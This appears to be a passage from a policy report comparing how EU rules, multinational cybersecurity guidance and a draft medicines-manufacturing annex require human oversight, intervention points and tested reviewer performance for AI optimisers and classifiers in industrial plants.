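A safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that is covered by one of the EU laws listed in the AI Act and requires a third-party conformity assessment, according to the draft Commission guidelines quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. Software that a plant adds to its control system years after building the tower may not belong to any such product. The consultation on the draft guidelines ended on 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. The new definition took effect four days later,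 so the final guidelines may have to differ from the draft.

If the optimiser were high-risk, the applicable law would depend on the equipment. Pressure equipment, which would include many distillation towers, is still fully under the AI Act, so Articles 14 and 26 would apply from August 2028. If the optimiser were a safety component of a machine such as a compressor, the Machinery Regulation would apply instead. Under the AI Act, a system in service before August 2028 would be exempt until its design changed significantly. A plant that retrains its model several times may therefore have to decide whether a new version counts as a significant change.

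If the optimiser is not high-risk, Articles 14 and 26 do not apply. Article 4 still requires the company to support its staff's AI literacy, but the Omnibus weakened this duty, and the company does not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving control systems still apply if the optimiser is part of a machine, whether or not it is a safety component. The EU's Seveso III Directive requires sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to have procedures for safe operation, including alarm management.

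An optimiser with good independent protection may fall outside the AI Act's oversight rules, even though its operators are just as likely to lose practice. The lighter treatment makes sense for preventing injuries, because the interlock protects people. But it does not mean that the alarms before the interlock work, or that anyone will answer them.

### Guidance from nine agencies in seven countries

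CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Nine cybersecurity, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies published it in December 2025, three from the United States and the others from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is aimed at critical infrastructure, but much of it also fits an ordinary factory.

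Its fourth principle, on oversight and failsafe mechanisms, starts from the position that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety. Companies should list their AI components and everything that depends on them, and log the inputs and outputs. They should define a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, so staff know when to repair the system or restore it from a backup. The logs should identify the AI's actions separately from those of people and other machines, so that an investigator can tell, for example, whether the AI or an operator opened a valve.

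The agencies distinguish AI that makes recommendations from AI that directly influences control. A company can put recommendations through its usual process for approving changes. Direct control needs more caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them. When AI changes control logic, the agencies recommend adding intervention points based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the system's state. For the tank in the worked example, a second gauge that disagreed with the first could trigger a handover to the operator.

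Companies also need to know the conditions in which an AI system fails, and how many false positives it produces for each real fault. Even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts, as in the earlier cost example.

The agencies warn that AI alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime, increase operators' mental workload and distract them, which can lead to further mistakes. In a fictional example about predicting generator failures, they require false alarms to be rare and alerts to give operators context and something they can act on. They do not set a maximum number of alerts per operator, so a plant still has to use the limits in the alarm standards.

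The failsafe part of the fourth principle recommends that AI systems fail without disrupting critical operations. It also recommends that companies add the new ways the AI can fail, and how to bypass or replace the AI, to their safety procedures and incident plans. Elsewhere, the agencies recommend training that preserves manual skills and thresholds for switching back to non-AI control. They do not recommend a takeover time or a pass mark for drills.

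The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because these models can make things up. This leaves room for some uses of the agents in the *OperAItor* benchmark. An agent might, for example, start a standby pump while interlocks independently protect the plant. But deciding whether to keep the plant running while a drum leaks flammable acetone is a safety decision, even if the agent's only command is to change the feed rate. Under this guidance, a person or fixed automatic logic should make that decision.

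The advice to limit AI control without a human in the loop is also hard to reconcile with alert-only operation. An optimiser that adjusts valves every few minutes would lose much of its value if it had to wait for approval each time. The fourth principle is a workable compromise: the AI acts alone within safe thresholds, and people intervene at defined points. But without tests, a company could claim to follow this advice just by marking the intervention points on a diagram.

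### Monitoring the human reviewer in medicines manufacturing

The draft of Annex 22, a planned addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice for medicines, comes closer to requiring evidence about people. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international body for medicines inspectors, consulted on it from July to October 2025 and received about 1,300 comments. In February 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of the year. By June, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), it expected publication in early 2027. The annex was still a draft in November 2026, when the consultant Sachin Bhandari described it in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

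The draft covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these critical uses, it allows models that stay fixed and always give the same output for the same input, but excludes generative AI and models that keep learning. An optimiser could therefore qualify only if it did not keep learning during production. EMA is reassessing this exclusion, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

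A company may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. If it does, it must describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process". The company must also keep records, and in some cases a person has to review or test every output.

The reviewer's performance can determine whether an AI tool reduces errors overall. Suppose staff used to misclassify 3% of production faults by severity. A new AI tool misclassifies 10%, but a reviewer corrects 80% of its errors and introduces none, which leaves 2%. If the reviewer starts to trust the tool too much and corrects only half of its errors, the error rate rises to 5%, which is worse than under the old process even though the tool is no less accurate than before. To match the old process, the reviewer has to correct at least 70% of the tool's errors.

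The company could measure how often the reviewer catches wrong classifications by mixing old cases with known answers into the reviewer's work. If the reviewer catches 16 of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Twenty cases are therefore too few to show that the true rate is above 70%.

Even a careful reviewer can miss an error that appears only across many cases. Bhandari describes a client's tool that classified manufacturing problems by risk. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it rated every problem as low or medium risk because words from its training data, such as "sterile", were missing, though some problems should have been rated high-risk. Each rating looked plausible to the people who approved it, and the company found the error only when it compared several months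 of results by site.

The draft published by PIC/S provides for dividing the cases a model will face into subgroups, for example by site, equipment or type of defect. Testing packaging problems separately would probably have revealed the fault before anyone relied on the tool. For an optimiser, useful subgroups might be summer and winter, start-up and steady running, or different raw materials.

The draft also suggests labelling low-confidence results as "undecided", which creates an intervention point. However, it mainly addresses reviewers who see a regular stream of outputs. An operator in alert-only mode may have nothing to review for months, so the plant would have to run drills to create test cases. The clauses Bhandari describes also set no response time. An hour may be fast enough for a reviewer to release a batch of tablets but too slow to prevent the loss of a reactor.

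In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration applied existing manufacturing rules to the use of AI in a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI to write procedures, product specifications and production records without adequate human review. BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* reports that staff explained a missing process validation by saying the AI agent had never told them it was required. The agency rejected this excuse. The case shows that a company can break existing law by failing to review AI output, even without an AI-specific rule, though it concerned documents rather than process control.

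### What each text makes a plant prove

The texts differ in whom they bind, when they apply and what evidence they require.

| Text | Status | What a company must show | Evidence about people's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | From 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products still fully under the Act | The provider designed the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | No set response time or success rate |
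| AI Act, Article 26 | The same | The deployer assigned competent, trained people with authority and support | No timed test, unless the provider's instructions require one |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | A learning machine stays within its task and movement space and people can always correct it | No test of operators in the rules on learning machines |
| Delegated acts on machinery | To apply by 2 August 2028 | The machine meets requirements that reflect those for high-risk AI | Not yet known; Article 26 is not on the list to carry over |
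| Guidance from CISA and its partners | Voluntary | Nothing by law; it recommends intervention points, failsafes and manual skills | No takeover time or pass mark |
| Draft Annex 22 | Publication expected in early 2027 | The model performs at least as well as the process it replaces | Training and consistency of reviewers, with records, where testing of the model was reduced |

None of these texts sets a general standard for how quickly or how often operators must respond correctly to alerts. This is partly reasonable, because operators may have seven minutes to respond to a problem with a tank but several weeks to deal with a worn belt. A law could still require each plant to calculate the available time and test whether its staff can respond within it. The draft annex comes closest, since it treats human performance as something to measure.

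A plant can prepare for several of these rules with one drill record. It should include the model version, the permitted range, the operator's training, the time of the alert, the time of the first effective action and the result. The record would support a claim of competence under Article 26 and show whether the intervention points that the nine agencies recommend work in practice. The plant would still have to choose its own pass mark, such as 29 successful drills in a row, which would support a claim of 90% reliability.
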